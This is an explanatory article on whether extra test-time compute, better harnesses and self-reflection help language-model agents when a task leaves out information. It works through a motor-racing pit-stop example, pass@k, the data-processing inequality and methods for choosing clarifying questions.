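# Whether test-time compute, scaffolding and self-reflection help language-model agents when the task is underspecified

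## Underspecified tasks and three ways to strengthen an agent without retraining it

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It reads a request, calls a tool such as a file editor or a database, reads the result and chooses its next action. Developers can strengthen an agent without retraining the model by letting it compute for longer, improving the software that runs it, or having it criticise its own work. These methods often raise scores on tasks that include all the information the agent needs, but many real requests leave some of it out.

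Take an agent with access to a database of motor races. A user asks it to count the "quick pit stops". The database records how long each stop took, but nothing in it or in the request gives the duration below which a stop counts as quick. The agent can pick 25 seconds, write a valid query and report a number, and the number will be wrong if the user meant 22. The unspecified threshold is an example from Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test from the data company Scale AI of whether agents know when to ask for help. (The durations here are invented.)

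### What a task can leave out

A task is fully specified if its text and environment contain everything needed to reach the intended result. It is underspecified if a goal, input, constraint or piece of context needed for that result is missing or ambiguous. If a column description in the racing database defined "quick" as under 25 seconds, the request would be fully specified, and an agent that guessed the meaning would have failed to check the database. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a practical criterion, which is that the missing information must be enough to prevent an expert from producing a successful solution.

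*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification formally. It describes a task as a set of variables, the constraints that link them, the values already known and a target to find. The task is underspecified if the constraints and known values leave two or more possible values for the target. In the pit-stop example, the target is the count and the unknown variable is the threshold. A threshold of 22 seconds might give 140 stops, and 25 seconds might give 900. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of variables that together settle the target in every case. Here *k* is 1, and it would be 2 if the user had also restricted the count to "the early seasons" without giving years.

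When a value is missing, the request gives the agent no candidates. The threshold for a "quick" pit stop, for example, could be almost any duration. When a phrase is ambiguous, it has several readings that each lead to a different answer, as with a request to filter for "countries in the Middle East". Trinh and colleagues class the pit-stop threshold as missing, though the distinction isn't sharp, since one could also call "quick" a vague word. They add a category for contradictions, such as a question about schools in northern California that names southern ones.

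*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reserves "underspecification" for missing information, while *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to both kinds and tests them separately. The wider usage is more convenient for comparing experiments, provided one checks which kind each experiment removed.

Gaps also differ by the role of the absent information. Pu and colleagues sort them into four types, which the racing database can illustrate:

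| Gap | What the agent does not know | Example request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Report on the pit stops." A count, a ranking or a chart? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Count the stops under 25 seconds in the latest data." Which of two databases? |
| Constraint | A threshold, filter, limit or rule | "Count the quick pit stops." How quick? |
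| Context | Background that fixes what the words refer to | "Count our team's stops under 25 seconds." Which team? |

The labels are not standard. In AM-Bench, a constraint is a rule about permitted actions, such as a ban on reading a protected file, and inputs are classed as context. A result about "constraint gaps" in AM-Bench therefore concerns permissions and provides little evidence about thresholds.

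*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) identifies three ways an agent can respond to a gap: it asks, it states an assumption and proceeds, or it shows no sign of having noticed. Asking means making a clarification request, an explicit question to the user for missing information or permission. Rereading its own query or checking a tool's output does not count. Asking is not always necessary. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1% of the time by default, although this often failed when the model or prompt changed.

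### Longer computation, better harnesses and self-reflection

Test-time compute is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. The simplest way to add more is longer reasoning, in which the model writes more intermediate text before it answers or acts. A reasoning-effort setting controls how much it writes. In parallel sampling, the model makes several independent attempts, and one is selected by a majority vote, a set of tests or a model acting as judge. In sequential revision, the model criticises an earlier attempt and writes a new one.

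*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that repeated sampling raised the share of programming problems a model solved from 28.8% with one sample to 70.2% with a hundred. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) systematically compared ways of using extra compute on competition mathematics. Revision suited easier problems, where the first attempt was often nearly right, while harder problems could call for parallel attempts or search. Choosing the method by difficulty matched plain parallel sampling with about a quarter of the compute. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected extra compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it, which is not why the pit-stop request is hard.

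Even with complete information, more compute does not guarantee a better result. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models extra attempts at programming problems. Keeping whichever of two programs passed more of the public examples produced 31 new successes and no losses. Having the model read three candidates and choose one lowered performance by 8.6 percentage points on average. Much of that loss came from judging steps that returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available candidate in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.

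A harness is the software around a model that assembles its context, runs its tools and manages its loop of actions. When the model writes a database query, the harness runs it, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. Older papers call the harness a "scaffold". Some authors still use that word only for the prompt and tool definitions that exist before a run starts, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) drops the distinction because harnesses keep rebuilding those parts during the run.

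The loop draws heavily on *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which had a model alternate between thoughts, actions and observations. An action, such as a Wikipedia search, can bring in outside information, whereas a thought changes only the text that the model reads next. On a fact-checking test, the loop scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone, but on questions that combine several Wikipedia passages it scored slightly lower, 27.4% compared with 29.4%. For the pit-stop agent, the harness determines whether the model sees the column descriptions, can run trial queries, and has a tool for asking the user questions.

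Self-reflection is a step in which a model reviews its own work and revises it or tries again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early version. One model attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. Another model call turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson, which goes into the context for the next try. The model's weights never change. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over repeated trials. The loop depends on some signal that an attempt went wrong, whether from the environment, a hand-written rule or the model's own verdict, and an agent that counts pit stops using the wrong threshold gets no error message.

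The three methods overlap. A harness can call the same model once as author and once as critic, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the model or the harness is reflecting. The critic's tokens also count as test-time compute. Researchers testing any of these methods therefore have to report exactly what they changed and what they held fixed.

### The three-condition experiment

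Researchers commonly measure how much missing information lowers an agent's performance by running the same task with full information, with information removed, and with information removed but a simulated user available. A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that has the missing information and answers the agent's questions.

Ambig-SWE (Vijayvargiya et al.) uses this design with 500 software issues that human annotators had judged sufficiently specified. In the Full condition, the agent reads the original issue. In the Hidden condition, it reads a shortened version that omits much of the detail, and it cannot ask questions. In the Interaction condition, it reads the shortened version but can question a model that has the original. In the pit-stop example, the agent would read "under 25 seconds" in the Full condition and only "quick" in the other two, but in the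 Interaction condition it could ask what "quick" means.

Full minus Hidden is the performance lost to the missing information, and Interaction minus Hidden is how much the conversation recovered. With the simulated user, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its Full score and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The prompt in that experiment required the models to interact, so these percentages measure how well they asked questions and used the answers, not whether they would have noticed that information was missing. The simulated user could also reveal which files needed changing, information that the original issue didn't include.

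The way the simulated user answers also affects the result. In HiL-Bench, the simulated user returns a stored answer only when a question targets a specific gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". An agent that asked for the maximum duration of a quick stop would get the threshold, but one that asked the user to clarify the request would probably get nothing. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues supplied no replies. They estimated the value of asking by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. This avoids the quirks of a simulated user, but it assumes that the answer is complete and that the agent uses it as well as if it had been there from the start.

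### Counting successes with pass@k

Many of these experiments report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of *k* attempts. Chen and colleagues took the measure from earlier work and gave the usual way to estimate it. Run each task *n* times, with *n* at least *k*, count the *c* successes, and average this quantity over all tasks:

$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts drawn from the *n* all fail. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

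As Chen and colleagues point out, pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of the *k* attempts. On an underspecified task, this can reward guessing. If three runs try thresholds of 20, 25 and 30 seconds and the hidden value is 25, the task counts as solved under pass@3, even though the user sees only one answer and has no oracle to choose it. AM-Bench therefore also reports how often an agent succeeds in every run. This measure can distinguish between two agents that each succeed in a third of their runs. An agent that solves each task once in three tries scores 100% on pass@3 and 0% on succeeding in every run, while an agent that always solves the same third of the tasks scores 33% on both.

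### The difference in gains

The three-condition experiment shows what missing information costs. To learn whether a method still works when information is missing, one has to switch the method on and off in both conditions. The difference in gains is the method's gain on fully specified tasks minus its gain on underspecified versions of the same tasks:

$$D=(F_{\text{on}}-F_{\text{off}})-(U_{\text{on}}-U_{\text{off}})$$

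Here *F* is the score on the fully specified tasks and *U* the score on the underspecified versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raising the reasoning effort lifts an agent from 60% to 75% on fully specified tasks, a gain of 15 points. At low effort it scores 20% on the underspecified versions. Three outcomes at high effort would mean very different things:

| Underspecified score, low effort | Underspecified score, high effort | Gain | Difference in gains |
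|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 2 points | 13 points |
| 20% | 35% | 15 points | 0 points |
| 20% | 45% | 25 points | −10 points |

If the high-effort score is 22%, removing the information has also removed most of the benefit of extra reasoning. If it is 35%, extra reasoning helps exactly as much as it does on complete tasks, even though the agent scores far below the 75% it reaches on those. If it is 45%, extra reasoning helps more than it does on complete tasks.

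A low score on underspecified tasks therefore doesn't by itself show that a method fails there. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents reach 80–90% pass@3 on HiL-Bench with full information, but about 30% at best with partial information and a tool for asking questions. The original experiment ran its models in a single harness, SWE-agent, and did not compare the same model with and without a method, so it cannot show whether another harness or more reasoning would have narrowed the gap.

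Task selection also affects how much gain a method can show. HiL-Bench kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, so scores without asking are near zero by design, and a method can show almost no gain unless the agent can ask. High scores on the fully specified tasks also distort the comparison, because an agent that already solves 95% of them can gain at most five points.

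The interpretation of the difference in gains also depends on which underspecified condition supplies *U*. When the agent has nobody to ask, the difference shows whether a method helps it find or guess the missing threshold. With a simulated user, it also reflects whether the method makes the agent ask, and whether the agent then puts the answer into its query.

### Three views

*Interaction Scaling* (Li and Shi, 2026) argues that longer reasoning and extra samples cannot supply information the agent was never given, because they draw on the same weights and the same prompt.

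A second view is that the same methods do help when they are used to find the missing information. For example, in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025), a model reasons about the possible solutions to choose the question that best distinguishes between them.

The third, which Trinh and colleagues defend in HiL-Bench, is that models can already ask questions but have had too little training in judging when to ask them.

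## The case that computation cannot supply information the agent was never given

An agent asked to count "quick" pit stops can reason about the word at length without learning what the user meant. Li and Shi make this argument in general form, and call longer reasoning and repeated sampling "internal". In their alternative, interaction, the model submits its work to something external, such as a test runner or a search engine, and revises it using the result. That result can contain a fact that was in neither the weights nor the prompt.

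### Fifteen coding tasks

Li and Shi tested the idea on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4, comparing four methods with the same token budget per task. In the first, the model reasoned for longer before writing its program. In the second, it wrote several programs, and an oracle picked one using the same tests that determined the final score. The other two methods fed test results back to the model. One used a single agent in a loop. In the other, the same model served as both a proposer, which wrote the program, and a reviewer, which turned test failures into a list of defects for the proposer to fix.

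| Tokens per task | Longer reasoning | Several samples, oracle picks | Single-agent loop with test results | Proposer and reviewer with test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

Sampling beat both loops at the smallest budget, but at the largest the loops solved nearly every task, while longer reasoning had stopped improving results. Sampling never got past 13 of the 15 tasks because an oracle can only choose among programs the model has written, and none of the samples passed on the other two. The proposer and reviewer solved those two because a failing test showed which input the program had failed on and what output the test expected. The same loop raised GPT-5 from 80% to 100% and Qwen3-235B from 71.1% to 93.3%.

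The evidence for a ceiling on reasoning is weaker than it looks in the table. One task is worth 6.7 percentage points, and Li and Shi ran the reasoning-only condition once. When they gave thinking a larger share of the budget, reasoning alone solved 13 tasks, against 14 for the proposer and reviewer in the same comparison. Self-critique without test results also helped, raising the number of solved tasks from 10 to 13 in a separate single run. Critique with test results raised it from 11 to 14 and used about 2,600 tokens per task instead of 7,100. Some of the gain from plain critique may come from the harness's rule of keeping whichever version scores best on the tests.

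The experiment also doesn't quite match the argument, because its tasks were hard but not underspecified. The tests checked behaviour that the tasks specified, such as the correct ordering of software version numbers, so a good enough programmer could have passed them from the text alone. Because one test suite supplied both the feedback and the score, the loops had access to part of the marking scheme and the reasoning-only model did not. The user would be the pit-stop agent's equivalent of that test suite.

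Outside feedback helps only if it depends on the thing that is wrong, a finding that carries over well to missing information. Adding the output of a linter, a tool that inspects source code without running it, left self-critique at the same 13 tasks, because the bugs appeared only when the program ran. On slides, a reviewer that read screenshots increased the number of layout defects, while one that received the measured position of every element cut them by 73%. The pit-stop agent can run its query and learn that the syntax is valid and that 900 stops took less than 25 seconds, but it would see the same output if the user had meant 22 seconds.

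### The data-processing inequality

The formal version of the argument uses the data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Under this theorem, processing data cannot make it more informative about something else.

Let *T* be the threshold the user has in mind. The entropy *H(T)* measures the uncertainty about *T* in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For 20 equally likely thresholds it is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which learning another variable, *Y*, reduces that uncertainty:

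$$I(T;Y)=H(T)-H(T\mid Y)$$

The last term is the uncertainty about *T* that remains once *Y* is known. If *Y* is the user's answer to "How many seconds counts as quick?", no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 4.32 bits. If *Y* is a coin toss, the mutual information is zero.

Now let *X* be everything the agent has to work with, including the prompt, its weights and whatever its tools return. Let *A* be everything it produces from that, including its reasoning, its samples, its critiques and its final count. For an agent that never asks, these form a chain:

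$$T\rightarrow X\rightarrow A$$

The arrows mean that the threshold can affect the output only through the input. If two users have different thresholds in mind but give the agent identical inputs, any difference between the outputs is due to chance.

The limit follows from writing the information that *X* and *A* jointly carry about *T* in two ways:

$$I(T;X,A)=I(T;X)+I(T;A\mid X)=I(T;A)+I(T;X\mid A)$$

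The term *I(T;A|X)* is what the output adds for someone who already knows the input. In this chain it is zero, because the agent made the output from the input and some random numbers. The term *I(T;X|A)* cannot be negative, since mutual information never is. Dropping both leaves the inequality:

$$I(T;A)\leq I(T;X)$$

If the request and the database would look the same whatever threshold the user had in mind, then *I(T;X)* is zero and so is *I(T;A)*. A longer chain of thought makes *A* longer but doesn't change *I(T;X)*.

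*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same inequality to personal assistants. A better model can make fuller use of what an assistant has observed about its user, but it cannot add anything to those observations. The paper also points out that the inequality gives only an upper limit. Showing that missing observations are what limit a particular system requires running it with and without them, as the three-condition experiment does.

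A pupil who writes −4 for (−2)² may have read the expression as −(2²) or multiplied −2 by 2. In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) prove that if a model has no other evidence about the pupil, its reasoning about the answer carries no information about the cause beyond what the exercise and answer already contain. A second exercise, such as (−3)², can provide more information because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6.

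Xu and Yu also derive a limit on accuracy, which is easier to use than a limit in bits. If the most probable cause has probability *p* given the evidence, no method of guessing from that evidence can be right with probability greater than *p*.

### Twenty equally likely thresholds

Suppose that the user's threshold is a whole number of seconds from 16 to 35, that all 20 values are equally likely, and that nothing the agent can read favours one of them. Suppose also that each threshold produces a different count and that the agent always writes a correct query for the threshold it has chosen. Its guess, *G*, is then right with probability

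$$P(G=T)=\sum_{t=16}^{35}P(T=t)\,P(G=t)=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{t=16}^{35}P(G=t)=\frac{1}{20}$$

The first step multiplies the two probabilities because the guess doesn't depend on the threshold. The last step holds because the probabilities of the agent's possible guesses add up to 100%. Whether the agent always says 25, picks at random or writes ten pages of analysis first, the user will get the right count 5% of the time.

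If the agent makes ten independent random guesses, the chance that at least one is right is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%$$

This is its pass@10. But the user needs a single number, and whichever of the ten the agent returns has a 5% chance of being right. The agent can do better only if something checks the candidates. If the user can recognise the correct count when they see it, they will find it 40% of the time with ten random guesses and 50% of the time with ten different ones. In both cases the improvement comes from the information about the threshold that the user supplies by accepting or rejecting counts.

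Testing guesses one at a time is a slow way to get the missing information. The first yes-or-no verdict provides about 0.29 bits on average, because it will usually be "no" and leave 19 of the 20 possibilities. One direct question, answered correctly, provides all 4.32 bits and raises the agent's success rate from 5% to 100%.

### Voting and pass@k

Majority voting has no outside source of this kind. It returns the most common answer in a set of samples, so it measures the model's own tendencies. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) shows that the vote settles on the model's most common answer as the number of samples grows. If the model tends to read "quick" as under 25 seconds, a thousand samples will return 25 more reliably than ten would, but that answer is right for one user in 20. If no answer is more likely than the others, chance decides the vote and the result is again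 right 5% of the time.

Voting can work well on fully specified problems because correct attempts tend to reach the same answer, while errors scatter. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, and the vote was right 45% of the time. The vote could succeed even on problems where most attempts failed, as long as the wrong answers were spread out. Voting has no such advantage in finding the user's threshold, because reasoning leads to it no more often than to any of the other 19.

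The vote also misses correct answers that the model has generated. In the Llama data, the 256 attempts included a correct answer for 88% of the problems, nearly twice the share that the vote got right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports a smaller gap with three models and 16 responses per question, where the vote was right 78.4% of the time and a correct answer was present in 87.7% of cases. A better selection method could recover some of these answers, because a mathematical argument can be checked against the problem. But choosing among ten pit-stop counts would require already having the threshold.

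Agreement between samples is also not a safe sign that an answer is right. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions and found that agreement among a few samples did not show which problems voting would help with. If the pit-stop agent's samples all agreed on 25, that would show only that the model consistently chooses 25.

Pass@k has the opposite problem of rewarding lucky guesses. Under the assumptions above, an agent that guesses at random and one that always says 25 are equally useful to someone who needs one answer, but their pass@k scores are far apart:

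| Attempts, *k* | Pass@k, random guesses | Pass@k, always 25 | One returned answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 14% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 5% | 5% |

A developer could turn the second agent into the first by making its sampling more random, and report that pass@10 had risen eightfold. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A model without specialised training reached a pass@k of 100% when given 8,192 attempts per problem. They propose reporting the share of tasks on which at least a chosen fraction of attempts succeed. If that fraction is 20%, the random guesser's score falls to zero once there are enough attempts to measure its 5% success rate accurately.

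Lucky guesses are unlikely to inflate pass@k when a task has several gaps that are hard to guess. In HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues put three to five gaps in each task and rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching or guessing. If a task had three independent gaps with 20 equally likely values each, a random guesser would have one chance in 8,000 of filling them all correctly on each attempt, and a pass@3 of about 0.04%. The risk is greater when a benchmark removes only one detail, that detail has few plausible values, and the agent gets many attempts.

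### Where the argument stops

The 5% limit assumes that all 20 thresholds are equally likely given the information the agent has. A model's training often provides evidence that some are more likely than others. If 60% of people who ask about quick pit stops mean under 25 seconds, a model that has learned this can be right 60% of the time without asking. Extra reasoning may help it reach that answer if its first guess was 30 seconds. The theorem then caps its accuracy at 60%, which is good enough for some purposes.

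The limit no longer applies if the agent finds the missing information in its environment. If a column description defines "quick", *X* includes that definition once the agent opens the file, and so contains all 4.32 bits. An agent that takes more steps exploring the database has more chances to find the definition, so more computation can lead to more information. Li and Shi's distinction between internal and external compute allows for this, since reading a file is an outside observation. However, a reasoning-effort setting may increase both kinds of compute at once.

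A more basic objection is that the inequality ignores how much computation is needed to make information usable. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted message in code. Mathematically, the message already contains the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal them. But anyone with a real computer can use the plans only after the message is decrypted. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of AlphaZero, which became superhuman at board games without human data by playing against itself under fixed rules. Mathematicians likewise derive new theorems from old axioms.

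On a fully specified task, the inequality places almost no limit on what reasoning can achieve. The text and environment determine the correct answer, so *X* already contains all the information about it, and success depends only on whether the model can work it out. The inequality therefore cannot explain the plateau in Li and Shi's coding experiment. They treat it as motivation and their measurements as the evidence.

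Finzi and colleagues also ran an experiment that separates information that is hard to compute from information that is missing. They took a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated it four times by a fixed rule. They trained a language model to predict the final row from the starting row with some of the cells hidden. With training, the model's prediction error fell to one bit per hidden cell, the lowest any predictor could achieve. The computation needed to reach that minimum grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This was training rather than test-time compute, but the minimum comes from the hidden cells and would apply to either.

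Finally, the inequality concerns an agent that never asks. A question contains no information about the threshold, but the answer can, depending on what the agent asks. For example, a helpful reply to "Should I include practice sessions?" might still leave all 20 thresholds possible. More computation could help an agent recognise that it needs to ask and choose an informative question, since it can attempt both with the information it already has. Huang and colleagues make the related point that an agent must recognise what is missing before it can obtain it.

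### The conclusion that survives

If nothing in the model's training, the request or the agent's observations distinguishes between the possible values of a missing detail, then longer reasoning, more samples, voting and self-critique cannot make a single returned answer right more often than a blind guess. If there is some evidence, the answer's chance of being right still cannot exceed the probability of the most likely value given that evidence. Raising that limit requires a new observation that depends on the missing detail.

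This leads to a prediction about the difference in gains. Let *F* be the agent's score when it has the threshold, *g* its chance of guessing the threshold, and *a* the share of runs in which it gets the threshold from the user. If getting the threshold doesn't affect how well the agent does the rest of the task, its score on the underspecified version is

$$U=F\,[\,a+(1-a)\,g\,]$$

In the earlier invented example, higher reasoning effort raised *F* from 60% to 75%. If *g* is 5% and the agent never asks, *U* rises from 3% to 3.75%. The model writes better queries, but the user benefits only when the guess is right, so the gain in *U* is 14.25 points smaller than the 15-point gain in *F*.

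Now suppose the agent can ask, and gets the threshold in 10% of runs at low effort. If that share stays at 10%, higher effort raises *U* from 8.7% to 10.9%, and the difference in gains is still almost 13 points. If higher effort also raises the share to 30%, *U* reaches 25.1%, a gain of 16.4 points, which is slightly more than on the fully specified task. The data-processing inequality does not limit how far extra computation can raise *a*.

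## The case that the same methods help once they are aimed at the missing information

An experiment that only gives an agent more reasoning or more samples may not show what the extra computation could do, because the agent can spend all of it improving queries that rely on a threshold it made up. A fairer test would direct the same resources at noticing that the threshold is missing, judging whether a question is worth the interruption, and choosing a question whose answer would supply the threshold.

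### Expected information gain

To spend computation on choosing a question, an agent needs a way to compare questions before it knows the replies. Expected information gain is the mutual information between the reply and the user's threshold, *T*. If *q* is the question and *r* a possible reply, it is

$$EIG(q)=H(T)-\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,H(T\mid q,r)$$

The sum is the uncertainty that will remain, averaged over the replies the user might give. Suppose again that there are 20 equally likely thresholds, from 16 to 35 seconds, and that the user answers truthfully. If *n_r* of the thresholds fit reply *r*, that reply has probability *n_r*/20 and leaves log₂ *n_r* bits of uncertainty, so

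$$EIG(q)=\log_2 20-\sum_r \frac{n_r}{20}\log_2 n_r=-\sum_r \frac{n_r}{20}\log_2\frac{n_r}{20}$$

The last expression is the entropy of the answer. A question is informative to the extent that the agent cannot predict the answer and the answer depends on the threshold.

| Question | Thresholds left after "yes" | Thresholds left after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it 25 seconds? | 1 | 19 | 0.29 bits |
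| Is it 20 seconds or less? | 5 | 15 | 0.81 bits |
| Is it 25 seconds or less? | 10 | 10 | 1 bit |
| Should I include practice sessions? | 20 | 20 | 0 bits |

The best yes-or-no question splits the possibilities in half. An agent that keeps halving goes from 20 thresholds to 10, 5, at most 3, at most 2, and then 1, so it never needs more than five questions and averages 4.4. Naming thresholds one by one takes up to 19 questions and averages about 10.5.

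The agent could just ask "How many seconds?" Kobalczyk and colleagues show that questions with more possible answers can be more informative, but they warn that such questions can also take the user more effort to answer. At the extreme, the agent lists every possible solution and the user has to read them all. The pit-stop threshold is easy to ask about because the agent can name the missing quantity, but often it can't. A request for "a function to search for an item in a list" leaves open what the function should return and how it should handle duplicates or a missing item. The agent has to find these gaps before it can ask about them.

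### Sampling solutions to find the question

Kobalczyk and colleagues' method, active task disambiguation, finds the gaps by having the model attempt the task several times and looking at where the attempts disagree. It repeats the following steps:

1. The model writes several candidate solutions that fit everything the user has said so far.
2. It writes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the model or an external tool works out what the answer would be if each candidate solution were the one the user wanted.
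4. The program groups the solutions by answer and calculates the expected information gain from the sizes of the groups, minus any cost of asking.
5. The agent puts the highest-scoring question to the user.
6. It adds the answer to the task as a new requirement and starts again.

Four programs for the list-search request show how the scoring works. The first returns true or false. The second returns the item's position, or nothing if the item is absent. The third also returns the position but crashes if the item is absent, and the fourth returns a list of every position. Asking what the function should return for an item that appears once gains 1.5 bits, because the second and third programs agree. Asking about an absent item gains 2 bits, because all four programs behave differently. The agent should therefore ask about an absent item, even though the request doesn't mention one.

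Active task disambiguation uses parallel sampling, the method that could not find the pit-stop threshold by majority vote. It turns the disagreement between samples, which a vote discards, into a question.

Kobalczyk and colleagues first tried the method on a shortened game of 20 Questions, in which a model had ten yes-or-no questions to identify one of 15 animals. After each answer, the model ranked ten guesses by likelihood. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if the animal was missing from the list. The researchers compared four ways of producing a question. In the simplest, the model wrote one directly. In the other three, it wrote five, and either the model chose one itself or the program chose the one with the highest expected gain. The program calculated the gain from 20 sampled animals, weighting them equally in one version and by the model's own probabilities in the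 other.

| Model | Writes one question | Reads five and picks one | Expected gain, equal probabilities | Expected gain, model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.9 | 5.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.5 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The two weaker models benefited little or not at all from thinking harder about the questions, but they improved somewhat when they thought about the animals. GPT-4o-mini got most of the improvement just by comparing its own questions. This suggests that a stronger model needs less help from the procedure, though all of these models are now old.

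The last column shows that using the model's own probabilities made the questions worse in every case, and for the two weaker models worse than writing a single question directly. Kobalczyk and colleagues conclude that the model favours some animals for reasons unrelated to the one the other player has in mind. An agent that is sure "quick" means 25 seconds would make the same mistake of relying on its own sense of what is likely.

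The method depends on varied samples, because equal weighting cannot correct for an option that never appears among them. If all 20 of an agent's candidate queries use 25 seconds, they all imply the same answer to "How many seconds counts as quick?", and the program will score that question at zero. When the model sampled ten animals, telling it to produce a diverse and representative set raised a measure of the information in a set of test questions from 0.46 to 0.57. Twenty samples were enough to choose questions that worked well on a separate list of 500 animals.

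Self-critique also helped. As answers accumulated, the model increasingly proposed animals that contradicted them, and having it check each proposal against the earlier answers improved its final guesses. Here the user had already supplied the facts needed for this check.

The second experiment used programming problems. For each question, the user either confirmed or rejected a test case, or supplied the output for a given input. A reference program played the user, so the answers were always right. On 48 problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, GPT-3.5-turbo started at about 44% accuracy. Four confirm-or-reject questions written directly raised this to 71%, and four chosen by expected gain raised it to 86%. On 47 harder problems from APPS, a collection that includes competition problems, GPT-4o-mini went from about 35% to 75% with input questions written directly,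 and to 87% with input questions chosen by expected gain.

Part of that rise comes from removing ordinary bugs rather than resolving ambiguity, because the answers became tests that later programs had to pass. Kobalczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that low initial accuracy may reflect the model's limits instead of a vague request. The comparison between directly written and chosen questions is more informative, because both groups got the same number of answers and the same filtering. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that the advantage of choosing questions shrinks as models improve. This holds on HumanEval, where the advantage falls to two points or less for GPT-4o-mini, but on APPS the same model gained about 12 points, more than any of the other three models.

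So using extra computation to compare questions improved results when information was missing. In the game, picking each question took 100 trial answers. Kobalczyk and colleagues consider this computation negligible next to the value of the user's answer. But their agents always asked questions, up to a fixed number, and the method does not determine whether a task is ambiguous or when the agent has learned enough to stop.

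### Deciding whether a question is worth asking

Information gain measures uncertainty, but a user cares about the result. An agent that is deciding whether to interrupt can instead calculate the value of information, which is how much better it expects to do once it has the reply. If *d* is the answer the agent gives the user and *u* is how much that answer is worth, the standard formula is

$$VoI(q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,\max_d E[u(d,T)\mid q,r]-\max_d E[u(d,T)]$$

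The agent asks a question when the expected gain from the answer outweighs the inconvenience of interrupting the user. Suppose a correct pit-stop count is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Asking for the threshold directly raises the chance of a correct count from 5% to 100%, so the question is worth 0.95. If the agent already knows that 60% of users mean 25 seconds, it can guess 25 and be right 60% of the time, so the question is worth only 0.4. Higher stakes make the question more valuable. If a wrong count is worth −9 instead of 0, and the agent has to return something, the value of the same question rises from 0.4 to 4.

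The two measures can rank questions differently. "Is it 25 seconds or less?" gives more than three times as much information as "Is it 25 seconds?", but if the agent can ask only one question, the two have the same value because either leaves it with a 10% chance of a correct count. After four questions, an agent that halves the remaining possibilities each time is right 80% of the time, compared with 25% for one that asks about a single threshold each time. An agent that looks only one question ahead can therefore underrate a good opening question.

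Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents without retraining them. They tested it on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, which differ in how serious a mistake is. The usual alternative is to ask whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold, which developers have to tune for each setting. The calculated rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned baselines on all four tasks, and scored up to 1.36 utility points higher when asking a question carried a large penalty.

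An agent that acts through tools can use the tools' parameters to list what information might be missing. A function that counts pit stops might require a maximum duration and a season, and the agent can record which values each could still take. In *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a system called SAGE-Agent uses such records to decide what to ask. It estimates the benefit of learning each parameter's exact value, then subtracts a penalty meant to discourage redundant questions. The paper models the exchange as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard description of decisions in which the agent cannot see everything that matters, in this case the user's intention.

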